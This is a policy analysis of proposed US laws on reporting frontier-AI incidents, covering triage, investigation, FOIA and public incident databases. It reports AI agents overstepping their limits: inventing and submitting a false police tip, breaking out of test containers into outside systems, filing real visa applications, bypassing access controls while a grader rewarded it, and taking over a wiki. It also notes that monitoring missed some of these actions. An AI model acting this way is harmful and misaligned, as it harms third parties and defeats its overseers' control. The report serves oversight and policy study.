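| Date of the event | 18 July | Required | Not listed |
| Date of discovery | 28 September | Not listed | Required |
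| Model, and whether in internal use | Claude Haiku 4.5, internal test | Internal use only | Not listed |
| What the model did | Invented a tip and submitted it | Required | Required |
| Why the law covers it | Possible loss of control | Required | Not listed |
| Instructions and permissions | No logins or purchases; forms not mentioned | Not listed | Only as relevant context |
| Safeguard that failed | Monitoring missed the submission | Not listed | Required if known |
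| Harm | None known | Not listed | Effects on national security or public safety |
| Who was affected, and when they were told | Philadelphia police, 7 October | Not listed | Not listed |
| Steps taken | Internet access switched off for internal tests | Not listed | In later updates |

Each bill lists only one of the two dates needed to work out how long an incident went unnoticed. An agency could require the missing date without new legislation. It should also ask companies to preserve their logs and the exact version of the model, which neither bill's reporting rules expressly require.

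A company might also submit a misleading report. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers to convey a false impression in transparency reports, but not in incident reports. General federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the government about something important, but that law would be harder to use against a report that was accurate in every sentence but left out the most damaging log.

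### Triage and warnings

Under the July text from the House of Representatives, the Under Secretary would have to review every report from developers but could ignore reports from the public. The bill sets no deadline for reviewing either kind, so an official could receive a report within 72 hours and leave it unread for a month. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* doubts that a new office in the Commerce Department would work better than CAISI.

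A small office would need a simple way to sort its reports. It could ask first whether the harm was continuing, then whether the same model was still running with the same permissions, and then whether other developers' systems might have the same weakness. The police tip would have ranked low on the first test and higher on the others, because many companies let agents browse live websites.

Moran's bill would give the commerce secretary 48 hours after receiving a report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm to inform ten congressional leaders. The developer could take seven days to file the report, so Congress might not hear for up to nine days unless the secretary had set a shorter deadline for emergencies. The ten leaders include six committee chairs but none of the senior minority members on those committees, so most recipients would usually come from the majority party.

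The 30-day deadline for less urgent cases seems to contain a drafting error, because the text from the U.S. House of Representatives applies it to supplemental reports. Under a literal reading, Congress would never hear about an ordinary incident if the developer filed no supplemental report.

The bill also lets the secretary share reports with law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section restricts access to officials who need the information and does not mention sharing with other federal agencies. If a report described a weakness in a power company's software, the Under Secretary might hesitate to pass it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which could warn other utilities. Adding a sentence that permits such sharing would resolve the uncertainty.

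Neither bill requires anyone to tell the victim. The 24-hour rule would not have helped the Philadelphia police, because a false tip posed no imminent risk of death or injury. Hospitals must tell patients about a breach of their records within 60 days of discovering it. AI developers could have a similar duty with a much shorter deadline, because an organisation can't change its passwords or remove false information from its files until it knows about an intrusion.

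### Reports from outside the company

The FRONTIER Act's confidential channel for the public would suit a victim like Hugging Face, which had the skill to investigate the intrusion, but it would have been little use to the Philadelphia police, who had no reason to think a machine had written the tip.

The Great American AI Act would have protected employees, who can see problems that victims can't, if they took a suspected violation to a regulator, the police, Congress or a manager with the authority to investigate it. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department had not decided the case within 180 days, take it to a federal jury. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this the draft's best-designed provision, noting that it covered the whole industry and that employees could not sign away their rights.

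The July FRONTIER Act dropped the protection, and confidentiality is a poor substitute because if only four engineers had seen a log, their employer could probably guess which of them had reported it. Restoring the earlier language would cost the government little and make the reporting channel much more useful.

Reports would also come from auditors. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk at a very large developer would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Auditors can read internal records, as METR has at Anthropic, but an IVO might report only twice a year, and only the largest developers would have to hire one.

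State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports under either version of Obernolte and Trahan's proposal. If Pennsylvania's attorney general had opted in, and the law had covered the false tip, the state could have passed the news to Philadelphia. Attorneys general would still depend on the developer to file a report. They would be more useful as a check on a federal agency that had received a serious report and done nothing.

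### Finding the cause and closing the file

An investigator would have four possible causes to consider in the police case. The instructions ruled out logins, purchases and destructive submissions but did not mention forms. The test ran on the live internet, and the company's monitoring missed the submission for more than two months. The fourth possible cause was the model itself, because a person given the same instructions would probably have known not to invent evidence about a murder.

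Unlike crash investigators, investigators of AI incidents can repeat the event hundreds of times. They could give the same model the same task on a copy of the website and count how often it sent a false tip. They could then add an instruction not to submit forms and count again. If the tips stopped, the missing instruction was probably an important cause. If the model began inventing evidence in emails instead, adding the instruction would not have fixed the underlying problem. Investigators can't run these tests if the company has retired that version of the model or failed to keep the exact instructions it was given.

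Anthropic's first corrective step, according to Bot Mutiny, was to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". A regulator should not close the case on that assurance alone. It could run the records from July and from the visa applications through the new monitor to see whether it flagged both. It could then add cases the company had not seen, to check that the fix worked for more than the known failures.

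To do this, a regulator needs the evidence. In August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked Anthropic for the logs of its models' break-ins. The company replied but did not release them. Casar (2026) complained that it had also failed to say how often a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container over the past year. As a single member of Congress, he cannot compel the company to answer.

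The July FRONTIER Act's reporting section would not give the Under Secretary that power either. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a very large developer, but not a company in the lower tiers, to undergo a new assessment by an IVO. Moran's bill is stronger because it lets the commerce secretary inspect records, issue subpoenas and question people under oath. But the secretary may use those powers only to enforce the reporting law, so a company could argue that they cover whether it reported an incident properly but not what caused the incident. Adding the causes of reportable incidents to the list of permitted purposes would remove the doubt.

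### A regulator or a separate investigator

Under all these proposals, the regulator, or auditors it licensed, would investigate incidents at the companies it oversaw. American aviation separates these roles. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. The board determines the probable cause and issues recommendations, but it can't make rules or fine anyone. The Transportation Department must reply to its recommendations within 90 days.

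Separating the investigator from the regulator matters most when the regulator is part of the problem. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the FAA's own data showed more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the same airport since October 2021. The FAA had not acted on these warnings, and it would have had an obvious reason to play this down if it had been investigating itself.

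The Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigates its own licensees. In late 2001, its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks, but agreed to let it run until February. The inspection then led workers to a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. The commission's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

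An AI agency would face this conflict whenever it had approved something that later failed. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the IVOs that judged the frameworks. The conflict would be greater under the MONITOR Act, because the government would have approved the model itself.

One practical objection to a second body is that few people can investigate a frontier model, and two agencies would compete for them. Another is speed, since NTSB investigations usually take a year or more, and by then a developer may have replaced the model. The board can work faster when necessary. For example, it issued urgent recommendations about helicopter routes less than six weeks after the Washington collision. The board lets airlines and manufacturers help gather the facts but excludes them from the analysis. An AI investigator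 would need a similar rule, because it would depend on the developer's engineers to explain the system.

A separate team inside the agency would probably be enough for the few serious incidents likely in the first years, if nobody on it had overseen the developer involved and it had its own power to demand evidence. If Congress chooses licensing, the case for an independent board becomes much stronger. Even an independent board would not protect the investigators from the White House. Trump removed Alvin Brown, the vice chairman of one such board, the NTSB, in May 2025.

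### Penalties for failing to report

The FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act both set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for failing to report, with each day counting as a new violation. Moran's bill sets the maximum at $2 million. Under his bill, the commerce secretary could impose the fine after offering the company a hearing and considering how serious the violation was and whether the company had tried to comply. Under the other two, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general would have to sue.

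If the US attorney general sued over a violation that a state was already suing over, the state's lawsuit would have to stop. It could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration could therefore protect a company by suing it and accepting a small penalty, if a court approved the settlement as a final judgment. Congress could prevent this by letting the state remain in the federal case and object to a weak settlement.

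The fines would be large for a company that was likely to get caught. BigLab, the invented developer with $9 billion in revenue over three years, takes in about $8.2 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would cost it roughly an eighth of its revenue. But if BigLab hid an incident for a year and thought it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most $36.5 million, or about four and a half days' revenue. Publicity about a dangerous model could easily cost it more. Raising the fine would help deter companies from hiding incidents, and so would protecting engineers who might report them, since that would make discovery more likely.

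## What the agency would publish about models and incidents

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the public would learn far more about frontier models than about the incidents they cause. The House text would require large developers to publish their plans for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, but neither the developers nor the government would have to tell the public when an incident happened.

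### What the public would learn about models

Companies, not the agency, would publish most of the information about models, on their own websites.

| Document | Who publishes it | When | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | One year after the bill becomes law, or 90 days after the company reaches the large tier, whichever is later | Anything within the bill's general redaction grounds |
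| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | By the release of a new or substantially changed model | The same; a confidential release can postpone the whole report |
| Annual audit | Large developers | 30 days after receiving it | The same |
| IVO assessment | Very large developers | 30 days after receiving it, at least twice a year | Similar grounds plus personal information, but only as far as reasonably necessary |
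| Register of large developers | The under secretary | No date set | Contact details |

The transparency report would be the most useful of these to someone deciding whether to use a model. It would cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments, and how much outsiders took part in them. But companies carry out those assessments under their safety frameworks, and only large developers must have a framework. QuietLab, the invented company with almost no revenue, could therefore release a model with a report that contained no risk results.

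The required contents also leave out past incidents. If a model broke out of a test environment, its developer could release it a month later without mentioning the escape, unless a risk assessment happened to cover it. The bill's ban on misleading transparency reports probably would not help, because it applies only to subjects that the report has to include. Congress could fix this by adding known incidents to the required contents.

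A developer that significantly changed its safety framework would have 30 days to publish a justification. Outsiders could compare the old and new versions and see, for example, whether the company had raised the level of danger at which it would stop a release. The bill does not require companies to keep old versions online, so somebody would have to save them.

Audits might reveal some incidents indirectly. An auditor has to describe any material departure from the framework, so if a company promised to investigate escapes within a day but took a month, the published audit could mention it. An IVO, the licensed evaluator that the largest companies must hire, also has to list the failures it finds.

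However, the duty to publish IVO assessments covers only regular ones. If an IVO withdraws its approval, nobody has to publish the supplemental report explaining why. The favourable assessment could then stay on the developer's website for months. Extending the publication duty to supplemental reports would prevent this.

The register would show the public which companies the government considered large developers. To register, a privately held company would have to name everyone who owned 5 per cent or more of it, including people who had sold such a stake in the previous five years. The bill requires the under secretary to publish a list of the companies without their contact details, but it is unclear whether the list would include the owners' names. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes a public registry but does not clarify this.

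None of these documents would have to explain how a company uses AI to build its next model. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose this. The information matters because the transparency report is due only on release, and AI agents can do a great deal of research before then. Large developers would send the under secretary summaries of internal risks, but these would be confidential, as would any reports about AI research under Moran's bill.

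Companies would object that such a disclosure could show competitors how fast their research was progressing. A short disclosure could avoid much of this problem by describing which research decisions still need a person's approval, without giving the methods or results.

### How much a company could redact

The July FRONTIER Act lets a developer redact its framework, transparency reports and audits to protect trade secrets, its risk-prevention mechanisms, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or when another law requires it to withhold the information. The developer must describe the kind of information it redacted and justify the redaction. It must also keep the redacted text for at least five years and send the under secretary a complete copy.

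The "risk-prevention mechanisms" ground could justify removing the most material, because a safety framework consists largely of descriptions of such mechanisms. A company might argue that even the test result at which it would halt a release is one. The under secretary could help by writing standards for the justifications, but the bill does not require such standards.

IVO assessments have stricter rules. A developer may redact them only "to the extent reasonably necessary". The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can ask the under secretary to review a redaction they think goes too far. The under secretary then has 30 days to decide and may read the full assessment in private. A developer that published an over-redacted assessment could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

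Journalists and researchers could not request a review, and nobody could request a review of a framework, transparency report or audit. Applying the IVO rules to all four documents would be a simple improvement, though it would give the under secretary's staff more disputes to settle.

The rules on audits also seem to contradict each other. One clause gives the under secretary a complete copy of anything a developer redacts, but the audit clause gives the under secretary and the US attorney general access only to the redacted report. State attorneys general would also receive the redacted version, so their copies are a weaker safeguard against a captured agency than they first appear. If the sponsors want officials to see more of an audit than the public does, they need to write that into the audit clause.

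### Five levels of openness about incidents

The proposals range from keeping incident reports sealed to publishing them in a searchable database. Between these, an agency could publish a yearly total, a summary of each incident with the company's name removed, or a record that names the company and the model. A searchable database could also include the findings of the investigation and let readers compare incidents.

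| Proposal | Who would receive incident reports | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (June 2026) | Commerce secretary, who informs ten congressional leaders | Nothing: sealed reports |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Under secretary and participating state attorneys general | At most a yearly total, through a report to Congress |
| Secure AI Development Act (July 2026) | NIST, from companies that volunteer | A public database of incidents that NIST's director selects |
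| SAFE AI Act (outline, November 2026) | Not specified in the sponsors' announcement | Not specified there either |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework (2023) | An independent oversight body | A public database of serious incidents |

Moran's bill is the most restrictive on disclosure. The House text exempts everything a developer submits from FOIA and from state and local disclosure laws. Any agency that receives a report from the secretary must apply the same protections.

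Even so, the bill does not bar the secretary from publishing. A FOIA exemption removes the duty to release a record on request, but an agency can often choose to release information it could have withheld. The secretary could probably publish anonymised summaries after removing trade secrets and classified material, but would not have to publish anything. The congressional leaders would learn of some reports, and one of them could describe an incident on the floor, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in debate.

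The July FRONTIER Act is slightly more open. By 1 January 2028, and every year after, the under secretary would have to send Congress and the president "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. The report would leave out anything that could compromise trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms or security. The bill does not require anyone to publish the report, although Congress could. An incident in early January 2028 might not appear until the report due a year later.

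The report would also be limited to incidents that the under secretary had reviewed. Those reviews would have no deadline, so an office that fell behind would send Congress a lower total, making frontier AI look safer. Requiring separate figures for reports received and reports reviewed would fix this.

Removing names is a poor way to anonymize reports in an industry with so few companies. If only five developers file reports, a detailed description will often identify the one involved, and officials who want to prevent that will have to remove the details that make the description useful. In aviation or medicine, by contrast, thousands of people could have filed a given report.

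*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the anonymity of reporters as one of seven design choices, separate from what happens after a report arrives. An agency could therefore publish a record that names the developer but withholds the name of the engineer who reported the incident.

Two other Commerce proposals are harder to place on the scale. The House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, describes a bill that would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws and support a national database. It does not specify who could search the database. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promised incident reporting and more transparency when she announced the SAFE AI Act, but her announcement did not mention public access to the reports.

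The provisions to check for in the December text of that bill, Schiff's MONITOR Act, and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act are a duty to publish incident records by a fixed date, a requirement to name the company, and an exemption from FOIA.

### What a FOIA request could obtain

FOIA lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, though large requests often take much longer. It must release a record unless one of nine exemptions applies. If an exemption covers only part of a record, the agency must release the rest where it can reasonably separate the two. A requester who is refused can appeal and then sue.

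FOIA applies to records that an agency holds, so the public could not use it to obtain a developer's logs if the under secretary never asked for them.

If Congress passed a reporting law that did not mention FOIA, and a journalist requested a company's report on an agent that had escaped from its test environment, the agency could withhold classified parts under exemption 1. A description of how a model helped design a weapon might qualify, but classification rules forbid officials from classifying information just to prevent embarrassment.

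Most of the argument would be about exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from someone else. The Supreme Court made this exemption much broader in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much individual shops received through the food-stamp programme. For decades, lower courts had asked whether releasing commercial information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too.

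Developers customarily keep incident reports private, and a reporting channel that the law calls confidential would supply the promise of confidentiality. To withhold the reports, the agency would still have to show that the information was commercial. A federal appeals court held in 2023 that information does not become commercial just because its release could cost a company money or damage its reputation. A description of a model's training would probably qualify, but the date on which the model entered someone else's network might not.

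Since 2016, agencies have also had to show that they can reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about what this means for exemption 4 after *Argus Leader*. The agency would normally ask the company for objections before releasing anything the company had marked confidential, and the company could sue to stop the release. The journalist might receive a useful document, but perhaps years after the incident.

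A specific exemption in the reporting law would make it much easier for the agency to withhold reports. Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act covers records that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. The agency would only have to show that the statute qualified and covered the record, not that the information was commercial or that releasing it would cause harm. Under Moran's bill, the agency could withhold a developer's whole report, including the date. The public might still be able to obtain findings from the agency's own tests, as long as they did not reveal what the company had submitted.

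Since 2009, any new law that relies on exemption 3 has had to cite that paragraph of FOIA. Moran's bill does, but the July FRONTIER Act exempts IVO assessments and their supporting materials from "section 552", the whole of FOIA, without citing the paragraph. A requester could therefore argue that the exemption is invalid. A court might well reply that Congress had made its intention obvious, but adding the paragraph number would avoid the lawsuit.

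A more important omission is that the FRONTIER Act has no FOIA exemption for incident reports. Its FOIA exemption appears in the section on IVOs and covers only material that the under secretary receives under that section, while incident reports fall under a different one. An agency might use the limits on access in the incident reporting section as a reason to refuse requests, but the clause that sets those limits does not cite FOIA.

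If Congress enacted the July text as written, a journalist could therefore request an incident report, and the agency would have to justify each part it withheld under the ordinary exemptions. The same would apply to the complete copies of frameworks and transparency reports that developers would send to the under secretary. The sponsors may not have intended this, and their summary mentions neither the FOIA exemption nor the yearly incident report. Companies will probably ask for a broader exemption once they notice the gap, so supporters of public access would be better off adding a publication rule to the bill than relying on the gap.

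Copies held by state attorneys general are a separate problem because each state has its own public-records law. Moran's bill would override those laws, but the July FRONTIER Act does not address them. According to CounselStack's copy of the statute, California exempts the incident reports that developers file with its emergency services office. Another state might release a similar document.

### Nuclear event notices and a confidential reporting hub

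Under FOIA, people have to request a record that they may not know exists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes many incident notices without waiting for a request. Nuclear plant operators must phone the commission within one, four or eight hours of many kinds of event, depending on the event's severity. The commission then posts a notice on its website, usually within a few days.

Each notice names the plant and gives the time of the event, the rule that required the call and a short description. A typical notice might report that a reactor shut down automatically, its safety systems worked and nobody was hurt. Most of the events are minor, so a regular reader can learn what a routine problem looks like.

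First reports are often wrong, so the commission adds new information to the original notice. If the operator decides that the event did not need reporting, it can retract the notice, and the commission records the retraction and the reason. For many events the operator must also file a written report within 60 days that explains the cause, the safety consequences and the corrective action. The public can search these reports too, although the commission withholds sensitive security information.

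An AI agency could use the same two steps. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, a notice in July would have listed three break-ins, and an update in August would have added the one the company had missed. Readers would have learned of the first three quickly and later seen that the company's original search was incomplete. The agency would need to leave out any weakness that hasn't been fixed, since explaining how an agent entered a company's network could help someone else do it.

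The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub that would rely much more on confidentiality. It is modeled partly on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots, air traffic controllers and others use to report mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA runs the system, so reports do not go straight to the regulator that could punish the people who wrote them. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details and publish many of the reports in a searchable database.

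The hub is also modeled on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which numbers each publicly known software flaw and names the affected product so that its users can look up the flaw and install the fix. The two precedents support different answers on whether to name the developer. Pilots can learn from a report of a confusing runway sign without knowing which airline it came from, but a warning about a software flaw is of little use unless it names the product. Many AI incidents are closer to the software case, because the danger may depend on a particular model that thousands of customers are using.

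The hub could reasonably protect the person who filed a report and still name the model. But because the scheme would be voluntary, a developer that feared the publicity could decline to take part. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) supported the hub as a way for the government to collect good data on weapons risks, cyber threats and illegal discrimination. Neither Moran's bill nor the July FRONTIER Act covers illegal discrimination. The organisation also backed the earlier Secure AI Act, which would have created a public database of safety and security incidents, so it did not treat voluntary reporting and public access as alternatives.

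### The visa applications at each level

The table uses the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed to show how much the public would gain or lose at each level. It assumes a law required the company to report them. The event is as Hoefer describes it, but the yearly figures and the findings in the last row are invented.

| Level | What the public could read | What it could not learn |
|---|---|---|
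| Sealed report | Nothing | That anything had happened |
| Yearly total | "Incidents reviewed in 2026: 14. Agents acting outside their task: 6." | Anything about this incident |
| Anonymised summary | "A model under test could not load a practice form. It found the real form on a government website and submitted it several times." | The company, the department, the dates and the number of forms |
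| Named public record | "Anthropic, May and August 2026. A model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none and said its systems were not compromised." | Why it happened and whether the company had fixed it |
| Database with findings | The named record, plus: "Cause: the test allowed access to live websites, and the instructions did not forbid using the real form. Retest after repair: no real forms submitted in 500 attempts. Related incident: false police tip, July 2026." | Logs and technical details that the agency withheld |

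If the report were sealed, the public would depend on the company to disclose the incident. Anthropic disclosed this one, but a company that had kept quiet would have faced no questions from customers or the press.

The yearly total could show whether agents were leaving their assigned tasks more often, but only if the agency counted consistently. Officials could record the visa applications as one incident, as two because they occurred in separate months, or as 20. A reader who saw only the total would not know which count officials had used, or that the State Department had processed none of the forms.

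The anonymised summary contains most of what another developer would need. That developer's engineers could make a practice page fail in their own tests and watch what their agents did next. A customer choosing between AI products would learn much less, because the summary would not identify the model. A journalist could not check the account with the State Department, because the summary would omit the department's name to avoid helping readers identify the incident.

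The named record would let outsiders check the company's account and ask better questions. For example, the dates show that the model submitted forms in May and again in August. A reader could ask Anthropic whether nobody noticed the first applications in time or the company's response failed to prevent more.

The database would be most useful for finding patterns. Someone who searched it for forms sent to real websites during tests would find the visa applications and the false tip that another Claude model submitted to the Philadelphia police in July. Together, these incidents suggest that Anthropic's tests gave agents too much access to live websites, and that other developers running similar tests should check theirs for the same problem. A reader who saw only one of them might take it for an odd mistake by one model.

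## The case for public access to incident records

A regulator can act on an incident report without publishing it, so the case for public access depends on what other people would do with the record. Supporters hope developers would learn from each other's failures, researchers would find patterns, voters would judge the regulator, and buyers would avoid risky products. They also want records that a new administration cannot hide. The US government has published company safety records in several other industries, with mixed results.

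### Learning from someone else's failure

Developers and customers can use incident records to avoid failures that could also happen to them, if the records are detailed enough to act on. In July, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in was detailed enough to lead Anthropic to search its own tests, where it found three more break-ins.

Incident records are more useful to other developers when they are detailed. In October, OpenAI published an account of an unreleased model that got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, adds that the automated grader scoring the model's work did not consistently flag this and marked some of its answers correct. A model trained on such scores may learn to get around access controls. Another developer could read the account and check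 its own graders, which it would have had less reason to do if OpenAI had disclosed only that a model had downloaded data without permission.

Surgeons who used faulty staplers had no such warning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of device injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE, which doctors search for problems. By 1999 the FDA was letting some manufacturers instead send periodic spreadsheets that only the agency could read, under a programme called alternative summary reporting. The aim was reasonable, because about 15 employees had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*.

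The FDA said the programme was for well-known problems, but many surgeons did not know how common these problems were. After a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016, manufacturers filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions and nearly 10,000 malfunction reports in the hidden database. Across all devices, the hidden database received at least 1.1 million reports between 2016 and early 2019.

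The exemption also distorted comparisons between manufacturers. Medtronic, the market leader, used it for staplers until July 2017, while Ethicon, the other major manufacturer, said it had not. Because Medtronic's exempted reports were hidden, a surgeon comparing the two companies in MAUDE could have concluded that Medtronic's staplers were safer.

Companies can learn from published records too. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the greenhouse-gas emissions of thousands of industrial sites. Tomar (2023) found that the sites cut their emissions by 7.9 per cent after the data became public, apparently because managers could compare their performance with their peers'. AI developers would find comparison harder because they may disagree about what counts as an incident, whereas carbon dioxide is measured in a standard unit.

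### Patterns that an agency misses

An agency has limited staff and its own view of what matters. Outsiders can ask different questions, but to answer them they usually need individual records rather than a summary.

Outsiders exposed one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 without any official record. In May, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). If the agents had used a private server with no public history, outsiders could not have rebuilt the deleted pages.

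In June 2019, the FDA released the hidden device reports, which went back to 1999. ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* put the total at more than 6 million. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* counted each report number only once and found 5.7 million incidents. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million, dental implants for 2.1 million, breast implants for nearly half a million and surgical staplers for more than 66,000.

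Within about a week, the reporters had also found 176 deaths. Manufacturers were not supposed to report deaths through the programme, except in certain heart-valve cases, which made up two-thirds of the 176. Manufacturers appeared to have revised only eight of the other 59 reports in later filings. The FDA replied that it normally contacted manufacturers about such reports, that some recorded a death by mistake, and that they made up 0.001 per cent of all reports in the programme. Medtronic said that one patient, whose death it had reported in connection with an insulin pump, had died of a stroke and pneumonia. The 59 reports are therefore fairly good evidence that the FDA was not enforcing its rules consistently, but weak evidence of hidden dangers.

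Before releasing the files, the FDA removed the codes that described what happened to patients, so researchers could not use the files to look for cancers linked to breast implants.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes crash reports for automated vehicles much sooner. Since 2021 it has required certain companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems, or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, anyone can download the report files, which the agency updates monthly. The files name the company and the vehicle and describe the crash, although a company can ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential: the narrative, the software version, and whether the vehicle was being used in the conditions it was designed for.

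Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida combined these files with other records in a 2024 study. They compared about 2,100 crashes involving automated or driver-assistance systems with about 35,000 involving ordinary human driving. Self-driving systems did relatively badly at dawn, at dusk and when turning, a pattern manufacturers could act on. But crash records alone can't show how often a vehicle crashes, because they leave out the trips that ended safely.

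In a 2023 study of 7.1 million driverless miles, researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, combined its crash reports with its mileage and found an injury-crash rate about four-fifths lower than that of human drivers. Outsiders could check the crashes against NHTSA's files but largely had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

### Judging the regulator

Voters and members of Congress can judge a regulator if they can see what it knew, when it knew it and what it did next. The surgical stapler records made that possible. From 2011 to 2018, the FDA received about 56,000 hidden reports of stapler malfunctions. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* quotes an observer who was surprised that the agency hadn't tightened its stapler rules long before. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told KFF that he had never heard of the reporting programme. The FDA at first published the list of exempt devices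 but later stopped.

Staplers lost their exemption in February 2019, after reporters spent months asking about the programme, and the FDA ended the whole programme later that year. Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database* reported that the agency's own review found more than 32,000 stapler malfunctions, over 9,000 serious injuries and 366 deaths. In 2021, the FDA moved staplers into a higher-risk category with more oversight.

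Publicity was probably not the only cause, because the FDA had already withdrawn most of the exemptions in 2017. But people could not have asked why the agency had waited so long until they knew the reports existed.

The replacement programme has a similar weakness. A manufacturer can combine 156 cases in one public report, and anyone counting reports would see only one. KFF found that 87 per cent of device types were eligible for this kind of reporting. An AI agency could avoid the problem by publishing the number of events in each report. It could also publish the dates on which it received the report and closed the file, so that outsiders could see whether serious cases were waiting too long.

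### Letting buyers, insurers and courts judge the risk

Public incident records might allow customers, investors and insurers to push AI companies to be safer, leaving less for the regulator to do. These groups would first have to be able to tell which companies were riskier, and then care enough to charge them more or buy from someone else. The companies would also have to respond by reducing the danger and not just the number of reports.

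Hoefer argues that incident records could show insurers which safeguards reduce risk and help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. A developer whose system failed in a way that a public record had described at another company a year earlier would find it hard to convince a judge that nobody could have predicted the failure. Careful companies could benefit too. Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

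The Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known test of this idea. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required American factories to disclose their toxic emissions every year. The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?* explains that disclosure was supposed to create public pressure while leaving companies free to decide how to reduce pollution. Reported emissions fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, and many people credited the publicity.

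Some later research is less favourable. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005) used data on individual oil refineries and differences between states, and concludes that the inventory's effectiveness has been overstated and that ordinary regulation of other pollutants deserves more of the credit. Earlier research had found that the share prices of heavy polluters fell, so investors noticed the data. But the refinery study suggests that disclosure worked mainly because state and local governments used the information.

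Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when states did more to circulate data on chemical releases, factories released fewer pounds of chemicals, but the risk to people's health hardly changed. A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so a factory can reduce its total without making its neighbours much safer. If the public ranked AI developers by their number of incidents, developers would have a similar incentive to eliminate the most common incidents before the most dangerous ones.

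Greenhouse-gas reporting is a cleaner test because the federal rule exempted smaller emitters, leaving a comparison group. Since 2010, facilities that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions to the EPA, which publishes the figures. The Energy Department was already collecting data on power plants above and below that threshold, so researchers could compare the two groups before and after the rule, according to the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants*.

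*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* found that power plants required to report their emissions cut their emission rates by 7 per cent. The effect was stronger at plants owned by publicly traded companies, which suggests that shareholders contributed to the cuts. That could soon matter for Anthropic, which filed in October to sell shares to the public. But companies that owned both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted some emissions to the non-reporting ones. An AI developer might similarly move its riskiest tests to models below a law's computing threshold.

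### After a change of administration

Publication protects past records much better than future ones, because a new administration can stop publishing records but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

NHTSA narrowed its crash-reporting order in April 2025, three months after Trump returned to office. Companies now have five days instead of one to report crashes that kill someone or send someone to the hospital. They no longer have to report some minor crashes, such as those where another car hits a self-driving one and causes less than $1,000 of damage.

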